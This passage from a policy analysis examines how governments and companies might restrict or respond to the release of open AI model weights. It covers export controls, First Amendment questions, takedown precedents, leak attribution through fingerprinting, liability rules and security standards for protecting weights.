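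A letter like this could therefore stop almost any American developer that announced its plans. It could also give the developer a clear choice if its only demand was that the weights stay private. The June letter offered no such choice, because it cut off models that Anthropic had kept closed. A developer that expects similar treatment has a reason to publish early and without warning.

Secrecy adds to the problem, because other developers can't adjust to a rule that exists only in a letter to someone else. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control based on the technical features that concern it, so that developers would know in advance which models they could not release. Neither approach would do much about Moonshot, which publishes from China.

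### Bills and laws on release

American legislatures have considered several penalties for developers, but the laws they have enacted mostly punish secrecy and false statements.

| Measure | Status | Main requirement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% |
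| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with faster reporting | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Senator Hawley's bill on AI trade with China | Introduced in January 2025; not law | Don't import AI technology from China or export it there | Up to 20 years in prison and $1 million |
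| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in September 2025; not law | Join a federal testing programme before releasing a large model | At least $1 million a day |

California's SB 1047 came closest to making a dangerous release unlawful. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and it defined critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. For a model trained with $100 million of computation, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $10 million. The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down, but legislators limited this requirement to copies the developer controlled. Open release would have been impossible if the requirement had applied to every copy. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models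 for their size and cost even if people used them harmlessly.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act let a developer publish a dangerous model after describing its risks honestly. The New York legislature originally passed a ban on deploying models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated its removal. Both laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵, according to an Epoch AI estimate in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026), so the laws would not cover the leading Chinese open models even if the states could enforce them in China.

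Hawley's bill restricts models based on the country they come from or go to. An American who downloaded DeepSeek's R1 could be importing Chinese AI technology, and one who posted weights online could be exporting them to China. On that reading, the bill would punish a student for using a harmless model but allow a laboratory to sell a dangerous one in Europe. The bill does not appear to have left committee. The Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley sponsored with Senator Richard Blumenthal, is better suited to the danger because a developer could avoid the daily fine by submitting to the tests.

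A newer proposal, Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), would reward release by exempting AI laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The exemption would not protect a developer from lawsuits over harm its model caused. It could still help an enforcer, provided that a laboratory kept it even if its model failed the evaluation, because the laboratory would otherwise have a reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

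### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

Any American penalty for publishing weights, including one that enforces a licensing rule, would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

1. The First Amendment protects the publication of technical information, even though some readers may misuse it.
2. Computer code can convey such information.
3. Model weights resemble code in the respects that matter.
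4. A rule that requires permission to publish is a prior restraint, which courts almost never allow.

The first premise is well established, apart from narrow exceptions such as helping someone whom the speaker knows to be planning a crime. The second rests largely on two cases about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled 2–1 that his source code was speech and that the licensing rule was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the export rules before the court reached a new decision. In 2000, in a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, another appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that judges must also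 consider what the code does when someone runs it.

Most of the disagreement is over whether weights resemble code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights mainly instruct machines. Nobody can learn much by reading K3's 2.8 trillion numbers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) makes a similar distinction and concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

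An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are themselves a form of "pure speech" because developers build them from human expression. On this view, a restriction should have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling need and use the least restrictive means of meeting it. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, defends the output of AI systems on related grounds, including a developer's editorial choices about training data and guardrails. His argument is about outputs, but it would also help a developer that wanted to publish those choices as weights.

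Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* doubts that a model's answers are messages from any human being, since a chatbot may give opinions that everyone at the company rejects, but it accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional. This middle position seems the most sensible. Researchers study weights to learn how models work, and a law could target a model because officials disliked its politics. But someone who uses weights to write an exploit is using a tool, and a narrow rule about that ability targets what the file does.

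If judges agree, they will probably apply intermediate scrutiny, as an appeals court did in 2001 in a case about code that unlocked DVDs. The government would have to show that the rule served an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdened no more speech than necessary. A limit on models that had failed a test for help with biological weapons might pass. A ban on all Chinese models would be harder to defend, partly because Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered "communist political propaganda" only to people who asked for it.

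Prior restraint is the hardest problem for an enforcer. American courts would generally rather let someone publish and punish them afterwards, because a censor can suppress harmless speech that nobody else ever sees. This approach suits weights poorly, since a later penalty can't retrieve them. In 1979 a federal judge accepted a similar argument and stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, because he thought the harm from wrongly allowing publication might be irreparable. The government dropped the case after about six months, when a newspaper published much the same information.

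A court order gives the enforcer one advantage over a statute. Someone prosecuted under a statute can argue that it is unconstitutional, but someone who disobeys a court order usually can't raise that defence at the contempt hearing. They have to appeal the order first and keep the weights private in the meantime.

A licensing rule could reduce the constitutional risk by adopting the safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case on film censorship. The Supreme Court required censors to decide within a short, fixed time, go to court if they wanted to ban a film, and prove their case there. A rule for weights might allow a few weeks for testing, after which the developer could publish unless a judge agreed to block the release. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment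 protections into any licensing system. The June letters would be a poor model for a rule on publication because they set no published standard and no deadline for a decision.

### Beijing's control over its own releasers

Chinese developers can't rely on such protections. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* says Beijing can undoubtedly stop its companies from publishing weights, through law or other means. So far Beijing has mostly chosen to help them. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says open weights let Chinese ministries and banks run models on secret data without a foreign supplier.

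In the summer of 2026, China's Commerce Ministry discussed export controls with developers, even for unreleased models. The proposals included simple licensing for weaker models and closer control of stronger ones, according to FDD (2026), an American think tank. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials also discussed tougher national security penalties for stealing AI technology.

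On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of controlled exports. It would ban six outright and require a licence for 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). A developer would need a licence to export a large model's weights if the model met any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
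- it ranks in the world's top ten on certain public measures, which include safety and training efficiency as well as overall performance.

ChinaTalk found no Chinese model above the computing threshold and four with more than two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. The draft export controls exclude technology that is already public, so K3 would remain unrestricted, but Moonshot would need a licence for a K4 of similar size. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) stresses that a first release does not count as already public.

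In practice Moonshot might get its licence at once. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, says the ministry promised to license open-source releases automatically, essentially on filing. But a model trained on what China classifies as "core data", its most sensitive category, could not be exported at all, and the draft also bans exports of certain AI technology for generating malicious code. The ministry hasn't yet said which open releases would qualify for automatic approval, so it could refuse one without changing the catalogue.

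The catalogue changes were still a proposal on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described them. But exporters have had to register any transfer of the listed technologies since 16 October. Registration is a notice, not a request for approval. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, says that it covers licensing weights for use abroad. ChinaTalk suspects that it also covers posting weights publicly, because the form asks about exports made without a contract, but Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) calls the range of activities covered unsettled.

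The draft may speed up some releases in the short term. ChinaTalk notes that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, and might later keep a model just below two trillion parameters, though the top-ten test could still apply to it. Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the think tank CNAS (2026), treats the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open models. The promise of automatic licences suggests that Beijing wants the power to stop a release more than it wants to use it now. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment expects China to find that some models eventually become dangerous (The News International, *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*).

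If Beijing did use this power, foreign threats against Chinese developers would become largely unnecessary. Moonshot might doubt that Washington will ever sanction it, but it knows that Chinese police can reach its offices. It would also know exactly what the government forbids, and a licence would assure it that it would not be punished if it complied. Beijing would not have to worry that a foreign government would retaliate against it for disciplining a Chinese company, or that a rival government would cover the company's losses.

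However, Beijing would judge the danger for itself. ChinaTalk divides the draft's aims into protecting Chinese intellectual property and state security. A ministry with those aims might hold back a harmless model that contained valuable techniques, and approve one that mainly endangered foreign hospitals. Outsiders who fear misuse would therefore need to persuade China to test for it, and would still have to deal with developers who release weights in other countries. The ministry's spokesperson said in October that China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading or escaping control. Washington would be in a better position to ask for common tests if it required them of American developers, for whom testing is still voluntary.

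## Court orders and takedown notices against published code

An enforcer that fails to prevent a release can still try to have the files removed. Companies and governments have tried this with computer programs for more than 25 years, and in 2023 Meta tried it with the weights of its LLaMA model. Copies survived in nearly every case, though some of the projects behind them ended.

### How a takedown notice works

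Most American demands of this kind rest on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. A website may be liable when its users upload files that infringe copyright, but the DMCA protects it if it promptly removes whatever a copyright owner identifies in a proper notice. No judge reviews the notice first. The uploader can reply with a counter-notice, and the site restores the file after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner has sued. Most sites remove the file before investigating the claim, because ignoring a valid notice could be expensive.

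Section 1201 of the same law bans tools for circumvention, which means breaking a digital lock on a copyrighted work. A program can violate this ban even if its author wrote every line and nobody has yet used it to copy anything. Companies send takedown letters about circumvention tools even though the notice procedure was written for copyright claims. A site that obeys such a letter can't be sure of the protection it would get for obeying a copyright notice, and the programmer has no guaranteed right to a counter-notice.

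### Programs that break digital locks

In September 1999, Norwegian 15-year-old Jon Johansen and two other people worked out how DVD encryption operated by studying a licensed player, according to The IT Law Wiki. They then wrote DeCSS, a small program that unlocks DVDs. Film studios sued Eric Corley, whose hacker magazine had posted the program, under section 1201. A New York judge barred him from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to sites that carried it. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the order in 2001. Protesters printed the code on T-shirts and turned it into a haiku.

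The DVD industry also sued Andrew Bunner and others in California for revealing a trade secret. It won a preliminary injunction, and the state's supreme court held in 2003 that such an order could be compatible with free speech. But a lower court threw out the injunction in 2004 because DeCSS had spread so widely that there was probably no secret left to protect. An Oslo court acquitted Johansen of criminal charges in January 2003, reasoning that he was entitled to watch DVDs he had bought, and an appeals court acquitted him again that December.

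In 2007 someone published a 32-character key that unlocked HD DVD films. AACS LA, which licensed the encryption, sent letters demanding its removal under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. According to the Berkman Center's *Digg's Battle Over DMCA*, Digg, a site where users voted on news stories, complied until its users filled the front page with the key, and then its founder gave in to them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, recounted that the key appeared on hundreds of thousands of websites and inspired a song. Princeton CITP's *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key* (2007) guessed that AACS LA had expected a few letters to be enough and kept sending them to avoid admitting defeat.

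The head of AACS LA's business group told the Los Angeles Times (2007) that he wanted to limit copying until the industry had disabled the vulnerable players. That was a sensible aim, and the studios were already shipping discs that the key couldn't open. BetaNews' *AACS LA* (2007) reported that the key was mostly useless by early May. The industry solved its problem by changing the encryption on new discs, but an enforcer can't make a similar change to weights that have already been published.

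The record labels' trade group, the RIAA, had more success at first against youtube-dl, a program that downloads online videos. GitHub removed the project in October 2020 after the RIAA complained that it bypassed a "rolling cipher" on YouTube and that its test files named songs by Taylor Swift and others. Some of the developers had received legal threats, according to Techdirt's *GitHub, EFF Push Back Against RIAA, Reinstate Youtube-dl Repository* (2020). EFF replied for the maintainers that the program read the same YouTube code as any web browser and did not break any digital lock. The maintainers removed the song references, though EFF said they were lawful.

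GitHub restored youtube-dl after about three weeks, according to The Next Web's *GitHub restores popular YouTube downloader three weeks after its takedown* (2020). It also promised that lawyers and engineers would manually review every future section 1201 claim, according to Engadget's *GitHub revamps copyright takedown policy after restoring YouTube-dl*. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, and few other hosts could afford to do the same.

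In February 2024, Nintendo sued Tropic Haze, the developer of Yuzu, an emulator for playing Nintendo Switch games on a computer. Nintendo argued that Yuzu's main purpose was to get around the Switch's encryption. A week later, Tropic Haze agreed to pay $2.4 million and permanently abandon the project, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The settlement equalled 80 months of income from Yuzu's supporters, who had been paying about $30,000 a month, Total Gaming Network reported. If the developers break the agreement, a court can punish them for contempt.

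PC Gamer noted that other people had already saved and shared Yuzu's source code. But Citra, the same team's emulator for an older console, also disappeared from GitHub, and in October 2024 the lead developer of Ryujinx, Yuzu's main rival, gave up the project after Nintendo contacted him. This case deterred developers more clearly than any other in this series, because Nintendo threatened people it could identify and who stood to lose far more than they could earn.

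### The gun files

Governments tried to suppress files that Defense Distributed, a Texas company, had published and wanted everyone to have. That makes the case the closest precedent for an order against a developer of open weights.

On 5 May 2013 the company released plans for the Liberator, a single-shot, 3D-printable plastic pistol. Three days later the State Department demanded their removal, alleging that public posting violated arms export law, according to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*. The founder, Cody Wilson, complied, but people had already downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times in two days. Copies were soon on the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay (Macpherson 2013, *Blueprints for 3D handgun take refuge in Pirate Bay*), and Wilson claimed victory in an interview with Popular Science (2013).

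Defense Distributed sued for the right to publish the files lawfully. In 2016 an appeals court refused to let it post them while the case continued, partly because the harm to national security could be permanent if the government later won. But in 2018 a new administration settled and agreed to allow publication, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law (2019). Eight states and the District of Columbia sued to stop publication, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked it. The dispute continued until 2021, when an appeals court let the government move control of the files to the Commerce Department, which still requires a licence for some of them.

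In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed for negligence and public nuisance, and that November the state made it a crime to send such files to unlicensed residents. The company first replaced its downloads with USB drives sent by post. In 2020 it resumed publishing on its website, but it now screens visitors and sends them the files by encrypted transfer instead of letting anyone download them. According to *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), it turns away people outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. The threats changed how the company distributed its files, but New Jersey residents can still look for copies elsewhere.

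Judge Krause and two colleagues ruled against Defense Distributed in February 2026. They held that the First Amendment covers code only when someone uses it to express ideas, and that judges must consider the code's technical form, its purpose and who is communicating with whom. The company hadn't explained these things about its own files. Under this test, a developer of model weights could point to researchers who study them, but it would have to show that the restriction affected that use. The earlier encryption rulings in Bernstein and Junger were better for programmers. Defense Distributed has asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, and New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026).

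### Meta's attempt to suppress LLaMA

Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, under a licence that forbade commercial use. It came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. A week later someone posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down. Someone also asked Meta to add the link to LLaMA's official GitHub page, CyberScoop reported.

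Users also put copies of the weights on ordinary websites, where Meta could send takedown notices. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero announced one such request and invited the uploader and Meta to discuss it in public. The site's chief executive, Clem Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights, according to Vice.

On 20 March a contractor for Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice about llama-dl, a script that downloaded the LLaMA weights from outside GitHub (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, because it treats a project and its copies as one network if there are more than 100 of them and the sender claims that most infringe. The programmer behind llama-dl, shawwn, said he had downloaded LLaMA from Facebook, not from 4chan. The notice came 17 days after the leak and removed a convenient way to get the weights, but it couldn't affect the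 torrents.

Meta claimed to own copyright "and/or" other exclusive rights in LLaMA. It is doubtful that copyright protects weights, so Meta had a reason to avoid a lawsuit that might settle the question against it.

The legal claim still influenced people who wanted to stay within the law. The academics who built the chatbot Vicuna from LLaMA at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so users had to obtain Meta's weights themselves. Businesses had good reason to avoid the leaked model, and other groups began training replacements they could use. Hobbyists, meanwhile, were running compressed versions of LLaMA on laptops within about two weeks of the leak.

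In June, two American senators, Hawley and Blumenthal (2023), asked Meta how it had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse. The company published LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, openly in July and allowed most commercial use. By then Meta had little reason to keep pursuing copies of the older model.

### Who could complain about a willing release

Meta could send copyright notices because it had not agreed to the copying. Moonshot invited people to copy Kimi K3, and the US government couldn't send a notice in its place, because a notice has to come from the copyright owner or someone acting for the owner. Anthropic would also struggle, even if it proved that K3 had learned from Claude's answers, because K3 is not a copy of Claude and American copyright doesn't protect text without a human author.

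Writers and musicians might have a better claim if a model has memorised their work. Two trial courts disagreed about this in November 2025. The High Court in London held that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy, because they didn't store the pictures used in training. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics they could reproduce. If other courts follow Munich, a music publisher might be able to demand the removal of open weights. But it could do so whether or not the model was dangerous, and it might drop the complaint in return for a licence fee.

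Section 1201 fits no better, because it covers tools designed or marketed mainly for circumvention, or with little other commercial use, and K3 has many other uses. Someone who fine-tuned K3 specifically to crack copy protection might break this law. An enforcer trying to stop the original release would need another legal basis, such as the export rules used against the gun files.

### What removal achieved

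None of these efforts stopped a determined person from getting the file. Some made it harder to get or less useful, and others drew attention to it. According to Gizmodo, the Liberator plans were the most downloaded item on The Pirate Bay after the State Department's demand.

Legal action stopped companies more easily than it stopped copies of code from spreading. 321 Studios, an American firm that sold DVD-copying software, closed in 2004 after courts barred its main product. Free software for playing encrypted DVDs survived, but some distributors of the Linux operating system leave it out for legal reasons, so users have to install it separately. This takes a few minutes for someone who knows what to look for, but many casual users never find the software.

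A licence or copyright claim mostly restrains people who care about the law. It would deter a bank from building a product on leaked weights, but not a fraudster. Removing download links and support affects both, though only until they find another source. Removal is therefore more useful to an enforcer worried about misuse, but a licence or copyright claim may do more to reduce the total number of users.

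### How weights differ from code

The history of code is only a rough guide to weights, because the files differ in size and in how people use them.

| | Code | Weights | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The HD DVD key took 16 bytes | LLaMA's largest version took about 130 GB; K3 takes 1.56 TB | Enforcer |
| Need for hosting | Almost any website can distribute it, and most users can run it at home | Large models need specialised hosts to distribute them and costly machines to run them | Enforcer |
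| Concentration | GitHub dominates, but alternatives are easy to set up | Hugging Face and ModelScope are the main sites | Enforcer, if it can influence both |
| Value of an old copy | Often falls without updates | The weights keep working unchanged | Releaser |

A complete copy of K3 takes up 1.56 TB, and a household that uploads at 20 megabits per second would need about a week to send it. BitTorrent can divide the uploading among many households, but each needs enough free storage to keep the whole model. An order requiring Hugging Face to remove K3 would therefore inconvenience amateurs more than the order against Corley did, which covered a program short enough to print on a T-shirt. It would matter much less to cloud companies, which have fast connections and a commercial reason to keep their copies. ModelScope could also continue to offer the files from China.

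Some programs become less useful without updates, so an enforcer gains by stopping their developers. youtube-dl stops working properly when YouTube changes its site, and an abandoned emulator may not run new games. DeCSS and the Liberator plans keep working without updates because old DVDs and 3D printers still work as they did. Model weights also keep working, so shutting down Moonshot would achieve less than Nintendo's shutdown of Yuzu did.

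The enforcer's advantages also depend on models staying large. If developers fitted K3's abilities into a 20 GB file, the same household could upload it in just over two hours, and many people could run it without a host.

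## Leaks that cannot be traced to a releaser

A government can punish the publication of weights only if it can identify who was responsible. A developer that wanted its model to be public despite the penalty could let the weights out through an apparent theft or an anonymous insider, then plausibly deny involvement.

| Kind of escape | What the developer did | Evidence that might show it |
|---|---|---|
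| Staged leak | Arranged for someone to post the weights, then posed as the victim | Messages or a witness linking managers to the uploader |
| Tolerated leak | Knew that someone was likely to leak the weights and let it happen | Warnings that managers ignored |
| Negligence | Failed to take reasonable precautions | Shared passwords, missing access logs |
| Real theft | Took reasonable precautions and lost the weights anyway | Traces of an intrusion |

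In all four cases, the same file ends up online and does the same harm. The evidence that would distinguish them is mostly inside the developer's own systems, and a developer that staged a leak would be in a good position to alter or delete it.

### The miqu leak

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user linked to it on 4chan, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. The model used the same prompt format as the French company Mistral's models. In most early tests it did at least as well as Mistral's best open model, The Decoder reported. Some people guessed that the name meant "Mistral quantized", or compressed. Others suspected that Mistral had leaked the model deliberately, because the company often released models with little publicity.

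Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, answered on 31 January in a post that TechBriefly (2024) reproduced. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. On the Hugging Face page, he suggested that the poster "might consider attribution" but didn't demand a takedown.

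*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed part of this account by comparing miqu's weights with those of Llama 2. Unrelated models would have had less than a 1 in 10³⁰⁷ chance of matching so closely. Two other models of the same size showed no significant match with Llama 2.

Anyone could download Llama 2, so this test doesn't prove that Mistral trained miqu, let alone show who posted it. The public has to rely on Mensch's word for both. His story is believable, partly because he admitted that Mistral had started from a competitor's model, but a company that had staged the leak could have told the same story.

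### What a fingerprint can establish

Fingerprinting identifies a model from traces that training leaves in its weights or behaviour. Training starts from random weights, and fine-tuned copies keep much of the structure that develops from them. Zhu and colleagues measured how closely the internal units of two models matched, then calculated how likely that match would be if the models had started from different random weights. They tested 210 pairs of models and identified all 69 related pairs. The method still worked on a descendant of Llama 2 that had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. It found no link between two models that the researchers trained on the same data from different random weights.

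Older methods of tracing a model's origin can wrongly link two models to the same parent when they were only trained on similar data. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on a model's random initial weights, which still identified the correct parent after further training on simple stories or computer code.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, turned several published methods into a tool that reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a mid-sized model. They tested it on 15 models whose developers had documented their origins. It identified the right parent for all 13 models that had one among the candidates, and made no false matches in the other 107 comparisons. That is encouraging, but a tool that made false matches almost 3% of the time could also get through 107 comparisons without one. The tool easily recognised a compressed copy of a Mistral model, which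 would help with a leak like miqu.

Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst error a tool like theirs can make, so it gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. They had in mind a July 2025 dispute in which an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu model and Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied copying. People argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 that is normal for unrelated models.

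If a suspect offers the leaked model only as an online service, investigators can't inspect the weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test such a model by querying it. Language models predict text from late in their training slightly better than text from early in it, and a copy shows the same pattern. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned models. For all but six, the chance that an unrelated model would show a pattern this strong was at most about 1 in 100 million. However, the test requires the original developer's record of the order in which it used its training data, and a developer that had staged a leak would be very unlikely to volunteer it.

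A determined opponent can defeat any of these tests, as Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge. Fingerprints in the weights also can't reveal distillation, because a model trained only on another model's answers starts from its own random weights.

A fingerprint also has to be compared with a reference, and outsiders don't have one if the developer never published the model's weights. A regulator could solve this by requiring developers to deposit a fingerprint of each frontier model when training ends. Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprints take up about 1.5 megabytes each and can't be used to run the model.

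### From the model to the culprit

A watermark is a mark that the developer deliberately adds to a model. A watermark shared by every copy identifies only the model, but if the developer gives each customer or employee a differently marked copy, the watermark can show whose copy leaked. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that fine-tuning often destroys watermarks, so investigators have the best chance of finding one in the first upload.

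Even a perfect mark identifies only which copy leaked. The customer who held that copy may have leaked it, a hacker may have stolen it from the customer, or the developer may have leaked that customer's version to shift the blame. Investigators would need access logs, payment records, messages and witnesses to determine which of these happened.

Governments have sometimes blamed the wrong party for a cyberattack. In 1998 the US Defense Department blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes this case and several in which the attacker framed someone else. For example, American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet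 addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics.

"Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution" (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses a mathematical model to show how one attacker's behaviour can encourage others. If North Korea, for example, attacks more often, it becomes the natural suspect for any new attack, so other attackers are less likely to be blamed. Similarly, if thieves often stole model weights, a developer could more easily pass off a staged leak as another theft.

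How much proof an enforcer needs depends on the action it wants to take. American prosecutors must prove an executive's guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but the Commerce Department can put a foreign firm on the Entity List if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the firm threatens national security. Baliga and colleagues found that seeking too much certainty can weaken deterrence, because a defender that waits for proof may stop acting on strong suspicion. But they also found that a defender should sometimes respond less when the evidence is especially ambiguous, even if it could commit in advance to responding more.

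Scholars of cyberconflict have tried to avoid the problem of proof by asking what a government did about attackers on its territory. Jason Healey's *Beyond Attribution* (2012) sets out ten degrees of state involvement, ranging from attacks that a government forbids and tries to stop, to attacks that its own forces carry out. Tim Maurer's *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018) distinguishes governments that direct hackers from those that support them loosely or knowingly tolerate them. After a ransomware gang shut down an American fuel pipeline in 2021, President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that it had some responsibility to deal with attackers based in Russia. The following January, Russia arrested members of another ransomware gang at the request of the United States.

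An enforcer could treat a tolerated leak the same way. It could ask the developer to send takedown notices, preserve its logs and admit outside investigators, and could punish a refusal without proving who posted the file. It could also ask the developer's government to investigate, though whether international law requires the government to do so is a separate question.

### Proof of intent or strict liability

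In the earlier example, a 30% chance of losing 40, or an expected penalty of 12, kept a firm from publishing openly for a gain of 10. Now suppose that it could stage a leak instead. It would gain less, perhaps 6, because it couldn't take credit or sell licences. If the enforcer must prove that the firm arranged the leak, and has a 25% chance of doing so, the expected penalty falls to

0.25 × 0.3 × 40 = 3.

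The firm comes out ahead by 3 if it leaks the model, so it does. The threat was strong enough to stop open publication, but it only changed how the firm releases the model. To deter the leak as well, the enforcer would need more than a 50% chance of proving its case.

Strict liability removes the need for proof, because the developer faces the penalty whenever its weights escape, whatever the cause. A staged leak again has an expected penalty of 12, which deters the firm. But a developer whose weights are really stolen faces the same penalty on top of its other losses.

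Punishing a firm whose weights were stolen is unfair, and it can also weaken the original threat because it raises q, the chance that a firm is punished despite keeping its weights private.

| Chance of theft if the firm holds back | q under strict liability | Expected loss that publishing adds | Choice when open publication gains 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 12 | Withhold |
| 5% | 0.015 | 11.4 | Withhold |
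| 20% | 0.06 | 9.6 | Publish |

In the last row, the firm is so likely to be punished for a theft that it might as well publish the weights itself. It could also improve its security. Cutting the chance of theft from 20% to 5% would lower its expected penalty by 1.8, and this incentive is the main argument for strict liability. However, a rival could steal a firm's weights and post them to get the firm punished.

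The law already holds people strictly liable for some escapes. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine, English judges held that people who keep something dangerous on their land can be liable for its escape even if they took care. Later courts excused owners when a stranger had caused the escape. The 1963 Vienna Convention on nuclear damage is harsher, since the operator of a nuclear plant can remain liable for accidents involving material stolen from it. Governments may cap the operator's liability in return, and the operator must carry insurance. Both rules are meant to compensate victims, so neither would justify a sanction that destroyed a company because of a theft.

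A presumption of fault seems a better compromise. The developer would be liable unless it showed that it had met an agreed security standard, reported the loss promptly and opened its records to investigators. A developer that had been careful and was still robbed could then clear itself, while one that had staged the leak would have to fabricate convincing evidence.

### Security levels and how far developers have got

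RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, is the usual starting point for such a standard. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's firm. A developer at SL1 can probably stop amateurs. At SL3 it can stop criminal syndicates and many insiders, and at SL5 it might stop even a leading state that had made the theft a top priority.

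In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* now puts them at about SL3. It also says that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, though using a model is not the same as obtaining its weights. Both security-level estimates come from outsiders, and an enforcer couldn't simply accept a firm's own claim to have met a standard, because companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, 2026).

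Higher security would make staged leaks harder to disguise. At SL3, a developer can plausibly blame a foreign intelligence service for almost any loss. At SL5, few outsiders could have stolen the weights, and managers would need accomplices to get them out. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires two people to authorise critical operations on the weights and a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. At one megabit per second, for example, copying Kimi K3 would take 144 days.

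That draft aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, because developers can't add secure buildings and specialised hardware at short notice. Anthropic's current policy recommends that the industry protect weights even from a company's own chief executive, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

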